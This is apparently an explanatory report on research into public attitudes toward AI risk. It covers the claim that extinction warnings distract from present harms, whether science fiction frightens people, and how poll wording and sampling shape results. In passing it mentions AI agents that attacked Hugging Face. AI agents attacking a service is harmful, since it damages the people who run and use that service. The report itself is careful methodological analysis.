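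The −0.42 only just missed significance after the correction. It suggests that people may see job losses or bias as less serious after reading about the end of humanity. But the effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of 0.42 there is unlikely. In the second experiment, though, each person rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm, while in the third everyone rated them all.

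People also began with more concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated these harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They thought the two kinds of harm would matter about equally.

The results are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, but the experiments share some weaknesses with the one on news articles. People answered soon after a single exposure, and nobody knows whether months of extinction stories would have a different effect. The comparison group also saw no headlines, so some of the increase in concern could come from reading any bad news about AI, and this might hide a small distracting effect.

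A rating scale also lets people give every risk a high score. They can express more concern about extinction without expressing less about bias, which they might not be able to do with a single vote or donation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the first two experiments to rank risks, which is closer to a forced choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. In a University of Zurich (2025) press release, Hoes says only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

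### Public concern and political attention

Many people who make the distraction claim are talking about governments and funders. The Wire Science accepts that people could in theory attend to both kinds of risk, but argues that "in practice, money and attention are finite". A legislature could devote its only AI hearing of the year to extinction even if voters were just as worried about job losses as before.

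AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes another way this could happen. The group argues that policymakers who assume artificial general intelligence is coming limit their choices on everything else. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" superintelligence receives.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test these arguments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reaches the same conclusion. It treats their findings as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

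The political version needs separate evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several of its steps. One form of the argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, people would not necessarily neglect present harms, since companies have reason to care about harms that damage their brands.

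Extinction warnings may also have less political effect than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that these warnings have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see little connection to their own lives. The authors work in advocacy and campaigning, so they have an interest in which messages succeed. If they are right, extinction talk is unlikely to crowd out other issues through public pressure, although it could still influence officials directly.

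Researchers could test the political claim by counting hearings, laws and research grants before and after prominent extinction warnings. They would have to look at totals as well as shares. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year debating AI, all of them on present harms. After a well-publicised warning, it spends 40 hours, with 25 on present harms and 15 on extinction. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 100% to 62.5%, but the total has risen by 15 hours. A critic who called that distraction would need to show that the parliament would have spent more than 25 hours on present harms without the warning.

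## Does science fiction make people afraid of AI?

Science fiction gives some people their first picture of AI, but the evidence that it makes people more afraid of AI is weak. Americans who watch a lot of science fiction tend to be at least as favourable to AI as those who don't. However, people who like technology may also choose to watch more science fiction, which could hide any fear it causes.

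The popular explanation combines three claims:

- Fiction supplies the images people use when they think about AI.
- Watching fiction makes people more afraid of AI.
- Fiction explains why so many people are afraid now.

The first claim could be true without the second, since someone can think of *The Terminator* whenever AI comes up and still find the film ridiculous. The second could be true without the third if the effect is small.

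### What people picture

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans that spring to describe AI in one word, and published the results in 2022 in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*.

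| Survey | People answering | Mentioned robots | Mentioned fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | 622 | 25% | 2% |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,936 | 29% | 11% |
| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 | 37% | Up to 11% |

(Nader and colleagues counted fictional AIs together with other future technology.)

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, but real robots now build cars and vacuum floors, so people who mention robots aren't necessarily thinking of fiction. Specific films came up much less often than robots. Of the 1,936 Americans, 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and two of the 622 Britons named the film.

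Films may shape people's ideas about AI more than people mention. Obozintsev concluded from participants' written answers that killer robots in entertainment give audiences a foundation for understanding AI. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a focus group member who had probably first learned about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. But this person came away with the idea that AI belonged to "a fantasy world", which doesn't suggest fear.

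Not all the images people associate with AI are menacing, either. When Nader and colleagues offered a list, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Only about 35% thought *The Terminator* and its sequels portrayed AI negatively, while 16% thought the portrayal was positive and 40% thought it was mixed, perhaps because some of the films include a Terminator that protects the heroes.

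In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, people who mentioned a fictional AI were about as supportive of AI as everyone else. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support), they scored 0.03 points lower after adjustment for other differences, a difference well within the margin of error. People who mentioned a danger, such as surveillance or job losses, scored 0.26 points lower.

The first claim was therefore true of a sizeable minority, but it may no longer be. All three surveys took place before ChatGPT was released, and many people would now think of a chatbot first.

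### The case that films frighten people

Chubb and colleagues found that many experts believe films shape opinion of AI. Films could plausibly do so because people absorbed in a story tend to adopt beliefs that fit it. Nader and colleagues cite research on this, and note that fiction has more influence when it is someone's main source of information on a subject. Until recently, few people had knowingly used AI, so most had little experience to compare with fictional portrayals such as HAL and Skynet.

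In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Bo, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reviewed research published between 2011 and 2023. They concluded that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI". They reported reviewing nine studies in the abstract but eight in the results section.

Much of that research could not have supported the conclusion. One of the nine works is a philosophical book about the moral status of machines, another sorts more than 300 stories into hopes and fears, and a third analyses 292 news articles about the Go-playing program AlphaGo. None of the three measured viewers' fears. The review also leaves out the 2022 panel study by Brewer and colleagues, which tested whether science fiction viewers became less supportive of AI.

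The most direct evidence in the review comes from Liang and Lee, who surveyed about 1,500 Americans for an article published in 2017. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, but the correlation was only 0.06. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it can account for:

0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, or about 0.4%.

Bo and colleagues also credit a 2011 article on robot ethics with the finding that 26% of people were highly afraid of robots and AI. Liang and Lee reported the same figure from their own survey, so the review seems to have counted one survey twice.

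The review uses Nader and colleagues' survey selectively. People who got information about AI from entertainment had 1.39 times the odds of believing that AI could replace jobs, and the odds ratio was the same for the belief about surveillance. But the odds ratios for people who got their information from the news were higher, at 1.45 for jobs and 1.57 for surveillance. People who used entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, the belief that films about Skynet ought to encourage most.

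### Science fiction viewers in the Delaware surveys

Paul Brewer and other researchers at the University of Delaware have done the most work on this question. According to the university's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say AI would do more good than harm.

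The gap shrank when Brewer and colleagues adjusted the same survey's results for education, income, politics, use of technology news and other differences. Each step up their four-step scale of viewing, from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day", was then associated with 0.04 points more support for AI on the scale from 0 to 4. That difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

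The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020 to see whether their answers had changed. Using the 1,017 people with complete data, they predicted each person's second answer from that person's first answer, viewing and other characteristics.

| Habit in March 2020 | Change in support per step | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction | +0.02 | 0.03 |
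| Following technology news | +0.10 | 0.03 |

The lowest and highest steps are three apart, so near-daily followers of technology news gained about 0.30 points relative to people who seldom followed it. The researchers attribute this to favourable coverage, since 55% of the news stories they sampled from those months presented AI as social progress and 33% as a danger let loose.

For science fiction, the estimate is 3 × 0.02 = +0.06 points, with a margin of error from about −0.12 to +0.24, so a fall in support of more than about 0.12 points over those six months is unlikely.

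Brewer and colleagues also found that the link with science fiction depended on how often people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. Their coefficients give

change in support per step of viewing = 0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × talk),

where news and talk each run from 0 (seldom) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone with average habits the result is about 0.01. For someone who talks about technology nearly every day but seldom follows news about it, the result is −0.25 per step, or −0.75 between the lightest and heaviest viewers. If that person also follows technology news nearly every day, the difference falls to −0.21.

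The researchers suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than friendly ones do, and that these conversations turn them against AI. This is the panel's best evidence for a frightening effect, but it is weak. Adding all three interactions they tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's answers. The largest predicted fall applies only to people who talk about technology every day but hardly ever read about it, and there are probably very few of them.

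A later survey found viewers more favourable and more worried at once. For *Artists or art thieves* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues questioned 1,035 members of opt-in panels in December 2022 about programs that generate images. Compared with people who seldom watched science fiction, near-daily viewers scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also scored 0.21 points higher on the belief that these programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. (The coefficients were 0.13 and 0.07 per step.)

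Science fiction viewers held stronger opinions about AI art in general. They may have thought about it more, or films may have shown them both AI's abilities and the harm it could cause.

### How enthusiasm can hide fear

People choose whether to watch science fiction, so viewers already differ from non-viewers before they watch it. Researchers call this self-selection. The invented figures below describe 1,000 people, half of them technology enthusiasts. In both halves, watching science fiction lowers support for AI by 5 percentage points.

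| | Viewers | Support AI | Non-viewers | Support AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 320 | 240 (75%) | 180 | 144 (80%) |
| Other people | 80 | 32 (40%) | 420 | 189 (45%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 272 (68%) | 600 | 333 (56%) |

Viewers as a whole are 12 points more supportive of AI than non-viewers, the same gap the Delaware survey found, even though the films have turned some viewers against AI. The gap appears because enthusiasts make up most of the viewers but only a minority of the non-viewers.

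Self-selection probably affects real surveys. Researchers have found that science fiction viewers are also more favourable to gene editing, therapeutic cloning and robotic space probes, which suggests that many of them like new technology in general. Self-selection could also have produced the small correlation that Liang and Lee found, if anxious people seek out dystopias.

The panel solves much of this problem by comparing people who gave similar answers in March, so an enthusiast's higher starting point is no longer credited to the films. But most American adults in 2020 had been watching films for decades. If *The Terminator* frightened someone at twelve, that fear was already part of their answer in March, and the panel could detect only what another six months of viewing added.

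The measure of viewing was also crude. Someone who watched the heroic android Data on *Star Trek* every night got the same score as someone who watched killer robots every night. If friendly and menacing AIs push opinion in opposite directions, their effects could cancel out.

### Experiments with pictures and labels

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) avoided self-selection with an experiment in the March 2020 survey that randomly assigned what people saw. Participants read a message that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs such as Skynet, while others saw no picture.

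People who read about progress supported AI more than people who read a warning. The pictures made no difference on their own, but Brewer and colleagues report that they did in combination with the messages. Support was highest when a hopeful message came with a friendly picture and lowest when a warning came with a menacing one. This combined effect is less certain, because two messages and four picture conditions make at least eight groups, averaging at most about 240 people each.

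If this pattern is real, a frightening picture has little effect until someone gives people a reason to take it seriously. The survey on AI art is consistent with this. An artist's tweet expressing concern about image generators lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points on average, with a larger effect on people who watched more science fiction.

But a still picture is a weak substitute for a two-hour film. Most of the participants had probably already seen many images of killer robots, so one more may have had no effect.

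Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, two political scientists, tested whether films affect opinion about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They explain on the website Good Authority that campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and that opponents of a ban accuse them of using science fiction to scare people. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used that label. They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

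Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if the questions about films came first. Self-selection could explain the first result, but it can't easily explain the second because the order of the questions was random. The second result is the clearest experimental sign that films can influence opinion of AI, although it comes from a small group of devoted fans and concerns only weapons.

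The result is compatible with the Delaware surveys. A science fiction fan can welcome AI in hospitals and still think it shouldn't decide whom to kill, whether or not *The Terminator* influenced that opinion.

### People who find the films realistic

Nader and colleagues also compared 455 people who thought that entertainment portrayed AI realistically with 175 who disagreed. They report that the first group was more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner. The percentages in the table are calculated from their published counts.

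| Belief | Found portrayals realistic | Found them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about AI's future (leaving out neutral answers) | 83% | 64% |

The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, which would mean that chance alone produces a difference this large in only one of 200 surveys. But when recalculated from the printed counts, the chi-square is 1.7 and the p-value is about 0.19, or nearly one in five. This comparison is therefore poor evidence that believing films makes people expect a robot apocalypse.

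People who found the films realistic were also much more optimistic about AI. They may have had *Wall-E* in mind as much as *The Terminator*, or they may have believed that AI could become very powerful and liked the idea. Their expectations may also have shaped how they judged the films, since people who already expect powerful AI have more reason to call a film about it realistic.

People's beliefs about AI therefore can't always predict their feelings about it. In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into cultivation theory, describing "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment. Surveys that measure only support for AI would miss this difference, because someone convinced by a film that human-level AI is coming might support its development and still be frightened of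 it.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether films and series make people afraid of AI, researchers could randomly assign thousands of adults to three groups. For several weeks, one group would watch films and series with menacing AIs, another would watch ones with friendly AIs, and the third would watch equally gripping stories without AI. Everyone would answer questions about AI before the viewing period, soon after it and some months later. Researchers would mix these questions with others so that few people guessed the study's purpose.

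Some participants would skip films or fall asleep. The researchers should still compare everyone by assigned group, because dropping the people who skipped would reintroduce self-selection.

The groups would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d²

people. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or nearly 1,600 people per group. A smaller experiment that found no effect would rule out only a large one.

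In one psychology experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood humanoids more clearly afterward than people who watched a different film. But no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have assigned people to watch menacing films over several weeks and then tracked their fear of AI.

Even that experiment would reveal little about the effects of watching science fiction in childhood. Parents would rightly object if researchers randomly assigned eight-year-olds to watch *The Terminator*, so a study of early exposure would have to follow children for years and record what they chose to watch.

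### How much of the worry could fiction explain?

The correlation of 0.06 gives a rough idea of what viewing could account for, if one assumes that it is entirely due to films frightening people. In the Delaware survey, the average person's viewing was about 1.1 standard deviations above the lowest possible answer. Suppose that half the public is afraid and that fear follows a bell curve, whose height in the middle is about 0.4. If everyone stopped watching science fiction, the share who are afraid would fall by about

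0.4 × 0.06 × 1.1 = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

That would leave more than 47% afraid. Self-selection or inaccurate reports of viewing may have hidden most of the effect. But even if the true effect were several times larger, fiction would explain only part of the worry.

The British survey suggests that people can dislike a story about AI without having heard it. Cave and colleagues presented eight ideas about AI, four meant as hopes and four as fears, and asked people whether they had heard each one in the media or in conversation. These are the results for the four fears.

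| Fear | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Only a fifth of respondents had heard the idea that people might come to prefer the company of AI, yet it worried as many people as the best-known fear and more than the idea closest to *The Terminator*. Even the supposedly hopeful idea of AI as a perfect friend concerned 30% and excited only 11%.

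Such reactions may come from more general attitudes. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) argues that deeper assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology, as well as talk of robots taking over, shape how the public thinks about AI.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers can miss the influence of *The Terminator*, because even people who have never seen it know what Skynet is from jokes and headlines. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often illustrate harmless AI stories with the film's robots. If the film has made everyone slightly more afraid, a survey within one country can't detect the effect, because there is no unaffected group to compare with. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic above, but it also leaves the third claim without evidence. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare countries or periods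 with different stories, but those countries or periods would also differ in many other ways.

### Should lawmakers allow for fiction's influence?

In a legal version of the argument, science fiction may lead to harmful AI policy. For decades, films and television series have shown computers, robots and androids that rebel, malfunction and kill, and these stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. The resulting fear may build support for pauses, moratoria and licensing. A pause might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, while licensing could stifle innovation and make a country's industry less competitive. On this view, policymakers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before they act.

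The warnings about pauses and licences deserve an answer whether or not films have frightened anyone. The proposed correction is harder to defend, because lawmakers would need to know the size and direction of the distortion. Frequent viewers in the Delaware survey were more favourable to AI, so someone who treated that correlation as causal would conclude that fiction had made the public too relaxed about AI.

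Where a belief came from also doesn't show whether it is true. A voter who first heard of autonomous weapons in a film may since have found good reasons to oppose them. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views on these weapons, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, which should be judged on their merits even if a film prompted them.

Fiction might influence lawmakers more than the general public. A few officials thinking of a particular film could shape a bill even if films had no measurable effect on the average voter. Researchers can't test this with surveys of the general public, but they could interview officials or look for references to films in hearings and draft bills.

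## How question wording and sampling change poll results

Measured public worry about AI depends partly on what pollsters ask and whom they ask. In the best recent American surveys, more people are negative than positive about AI in general, but the size of the gap varies greatly with the wording, and the gap sometimes disappears on narrower questions.

### Five surveys that point the same way

Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five probability-sample surveys of American adults. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Two of the surveys asked about daily life in different ways, one by the Pew Research Center and the other in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026).

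| | Pew, June 2026 | Quinnipiac, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to judge | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel | What AI will do in their day-to-day life |
| Negative answer | "More concerned than excited": 52% | "More harm than good": 55% |
| Middle answer | Equally concerned and excited: 37% | Not offered |
| Positive answer | "More excited than concerned": 9% | "More good than harm": 34% |

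The negative shares are almost the same, but the positive ones are not. Among people who took a side, the negative share was

- Pew: 52 ÷ (52 + 9) = 85%
- Quinnipiac: 55 ÷ (55 + 34) = 62%

A journalist could therefore correctly report that critics outnumber enthusiasts by almost six to one, or by about three to two.

Pew's middle answer explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If Pew had made the 37% who gave that answer choose a side, about 28 of those 37 points would have needed to go to "excited" to match Quinnipiac's split. That would be surprisingly lopsided for people who had just called themselves evenly divided. Another likely reason is that Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked about results, and someone can feel uneasy about AI and still expect it to save them time.

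A middle answer doesn't always produce a split as extreme as Pew's, either. Another of Roser's five surveys, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was the second wave of a study that began in February. In the first wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center counted 556 people with a negative view of AI, 238 with a positive one and 420 who were equally positive and negative. Among those who took a side, 70% were negative. (These are raw counts, before weighting.)

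Leaving out respondents in the middle can make opinion look more divided than it is. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a British government survey in which 28% of adults said AI had more risks than benefits and 14% said the opposite. Pessimists were twice as common as optimists, but the largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal.

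Pollsters can also ask about concern and excitement separately. When Quinnipiac did so in March, 80% of people were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both.

Roser's title is too broad if it covers every question about AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, and 27% expected more good than harm. For health care the figures were 45% and 43%, a difference well within the poll's margin of error. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* discusses a 2025 Ipsos survey in which Americans divided almost evenly on whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" had more benefits than drawbacks. The paper also describes repeating one of the polls with 500 adults and interviewing them about their answers. It concludes that people had different kinds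 of AI in mind.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose Research poll that found another near-tie, with 44% of Americans optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. The poll's report led instead with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". ITIF, which has its own positions on AI policy, is right that choosing a headline figure is an editorial decision. But it also makes an editorial decision when it treats the near-tie as the public's real opinion and dismisses the superintelligence question as science fiction. People can be hopeful about AI's future and still think a superintelligent AI would be harmful.

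### What "73% concerned" measures

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among respondents, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The top two answers add up to 73%, which Roser reports as the share who "believe there is a risk that AI could threaten the survival of humanity". That is a reasonable inference, since few people worry about things they consider impossible. But Quinnipiac's question measured only concern, not whether people believe the risk exists, how probable they think it is, or whether they rank it above other worries.

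People can believe in a risk without being concerned about it. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* reports that 76% of American voters in an August 2023 YouGov poll saw AI as a potential threat to humanity's existence. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) describes the question as whether AI "could someday pose a threat", and reports that 62% of voters were concerned about AI's growth. So at least 14% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's existence but weren't concerned about its growth. They may have thought the danger was far off or too unlikely to worry about. If the same is true today, more than 73% of Americans could believe there is some risk.

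Concern is also a poor guide to how likely people think extinction is. One person might be very concerned about a 1% chance because so much is at stake, while another might put the chance at 20% and not worry because extinction seems far off. The words "could potentially" make it easy for both to say they are concerned. Pollsters have to ask for a number and a date to learn what probability people have in mind.

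A ranking requires people to compare risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports results from a 2018 American survey in which people rated the likelihood and impact of global risks.

| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
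| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI came last among these five on both measures, although "harmful consequences" covers far more than extinction. The survey is too old to show how people would rank AI now, but it shows that a ranking can add information that a question about AI alone would miss. A person who gave AI a 45% chance of doing harm would probably have said they were concerned about it, but might still have worried more about cyber attacks.

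When Quinnipiac asked in its September poll which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own.

Some people who said they were very concerned about human survival may also have been expressing a general dislike of AI. The share who were very concerned about survival in September, 38%, was the same as the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI in general in March. But people don't say they are concerned about everything related to AI. In the March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Someone reporting "fear of job losses" could cite either figure.

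### Agreeing, guessing and question order

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement. The results can be skewed by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose 10% of people agree with anything, and the other 90% are evenly divided on whether AI threatens humanity. Then 45% + 10% = 55% would agree that it does, and 55% would also agree that it doesn't. Pollsters can detect this by giving one statement to a random half of the sample and the opposite statement to the other half. In this example, the two results add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points are the share of people who would agree with either statement.

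Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, probably accounts for only part of the high levels of agreement in AI polls. In a poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. But only 29% in each party agreed that AI would make them more productive, and about a fifth agreed that it would make people less lonely, even though acquiescence would have raised agreement with those statements too.

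Other statements get wide agreement because almost nobody holds the opposite view. In a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 92% of people in Europe and the United States agreed that AI needs careful management. Few people would argue for careless management, so the figure provides little information about which rules the public wants.

People also answer questions they have never thought about, especially when they aren't offered a "don't know" option. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023 offered one.

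Many people may choose "don't know enough" when a poll offers it as an answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, interviewers offered it when they asked whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Of all respondents, 46% chose it, as did 69% of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI. Interviewers did not offer that option when they asked whether AI would do more good or harm in respondents' daily lives. On that question, only 17% of the low-knowledge group gave no opinion, and 61% expected more harm.

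Some of that 61% might have chosen "don't know" if it had been offered. But judging who leads AI development also takes more knowledge than having a feeling about AI. To separate the two explanations, pollsters would have to ask the same question with and without a "don't know" option.

Earlier questions can also influence later answers. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may answer based on what they have just read, or try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Quinnipiac's March questionnaire lists the questions about excitement and concern before the one about good and harm. Someone who has just said they are very concerned might feel awkward predicting that AI will do more good than harm. Randomising the order would show whether it affects the answers. Order did matter for devoted science fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's experiment on autonomous weapons.

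### When the definition changes

Pollsters often define AI before asking about it, and their examples can influence people's answers. In 2021, Pew told people that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. By 2026 it was asking about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without defining it.

Roser notes that Pew treats the results as a single trend, in which the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one to more than five to one. The old definition mentioned recognising pictures, which sounds fairly harmless and may have made people less worried, so the new wording could account for some of the rise. Pew could have measured the effect of the change by giving the old wording to a random half of the 2026 sample.

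Swapping one term for another may matter less. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked people which applications used the technology. The answers changed little whether the question said AI, robots or both. The experiment tested what people thought the words covered, not how they felt about them.

Even identical wording doesn't make polls from different years fully comparable, because what people understand by "AI" can change. Someone asked about "AI" in 2021 might have thought of a voice assistant, while someone asked in 2026 might think of a chatbot or of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A change in their answers could be a reasonable response to new technology.

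### Support for pausing AI

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a pause. The question mentioned no objections. Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

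The question looks loaded. YouGov tested this in a second poll that month by randomly dividing people into three groups and giving each a different introduction.

| Introduction | Support for a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The case for a pause | 61% |
| The cases for and against | 60% |

A majority supported a pause however YouGov introduced it, and the one-sided introduction raised support by only about 3 points compared with no introduction. Most people had probably heard little about the letter, but its basic idea of being careful with a risky technology is easy to grasp without an introduction.

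The one-sided introduction also produced 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. The gap between the polls was larger than any gap between the introductions. If the first sample had been random, its margin of error would have been

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 20,810) = 0.7 percentage points,

so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Opinion may have changed, or the two polls may have reached different kinds of people. In either case, someone who compared the 69% with the 58% and blamed the whole difference on wording would have been wrong. Only random assignment within one poll can isolate the effect of the wording.

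Later questions described different kinds of pause and offered different answers.

| Pollster and date | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | "A legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
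| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% |

The 49% figure comes from a list by the research group AI Impacts, which puts opposition at 25% and notes that the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution. People may have liked the legal compulsion less than the pause itself. In another 2023 survey, which presented both sides of the argument and offered a neutral answer, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. An informal survey of 1,484 people on the recruitment site Prolific found more opposition than support.

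Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* attributes the proposal to "some experts" but mentions no experts who disagree. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports the 64% figure from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter. Their involvement is a reason to read the question before quoting the result, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

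Quinnipiac's figure is much lower because its question offered alternatives. Only 30% wanted companies to stop, but another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who prefer slowing down would probably say yes to a pause if the only other answer were no. Opposing campaigners could therefore both quote polls accurately, with one reporting that two-thirds of Americans support a pause and the other that only three in ten want development to stop.

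None of these pause proposals mentioned a drawback. People might be less keen on a pause if it delayed a new cancer treatment or let Chinese companies take the lead. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in another question, and 86% still supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same sample wanted companies to stop or slow down, so most of them may have seen the delay as an advantage. A better test would mention a specific loss to a random half of the sample.

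### Why opt-in panels can mislead

Even a well-worded question can give misleading results if the respondents don't represent the population. Roser left out polls that used opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, usually for money or rewards. Most research on AI opinion does not exclude such panels. Dreksler and colleagues analysed a database of studies. Of those that could be classified by sampling method, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population.

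Roser gives an example of how opt-in polls can mislead. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew put the same question to its own panel, whose members it recruits at random, the figure was 3%.

The likely cause is people who rush through surveys for the reward. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on survey methods, explains that these bogus respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". If *t* is the true share who agree and *b* is the share of respondents who agree with everything, the poll will show

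measured share = t × (1 − b) + b.

To turn 3% into 20%, *b* would have to be about 17.5%. The table shows how *b* values of 5% and 17.5% would change other results.

| True share who agree | Measured with 5% bogus | Measured with 17.5% bogus |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% | 83.5% |

Bogus answers make rare beliefs look much more common than they are but have little effect on figures for common ones. This fits Kennedy's advice that opt-in polls can work for questions such as whether adults approve of the president, but do badly on rare behaviour and on young adults. In AI research, figures for unusual habits are the most likely to be inflated. Quinnipiac's March poll, which used randomly generated phone numbers, found that 5% of Americans had used AI for companionship. If another 5% of respondents in an opt-in poll were bogus and all answered yes, the poll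 would report almost 10%.

A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of bogus answers grows in proportion. Probability samples have problems too, since many of the people pollsters select never reply. Kennedy points out that some probability polls in recent elections were badly wrong because of poor weighting, the adjustment meant to make a sample match the population.

### Answers written by AI

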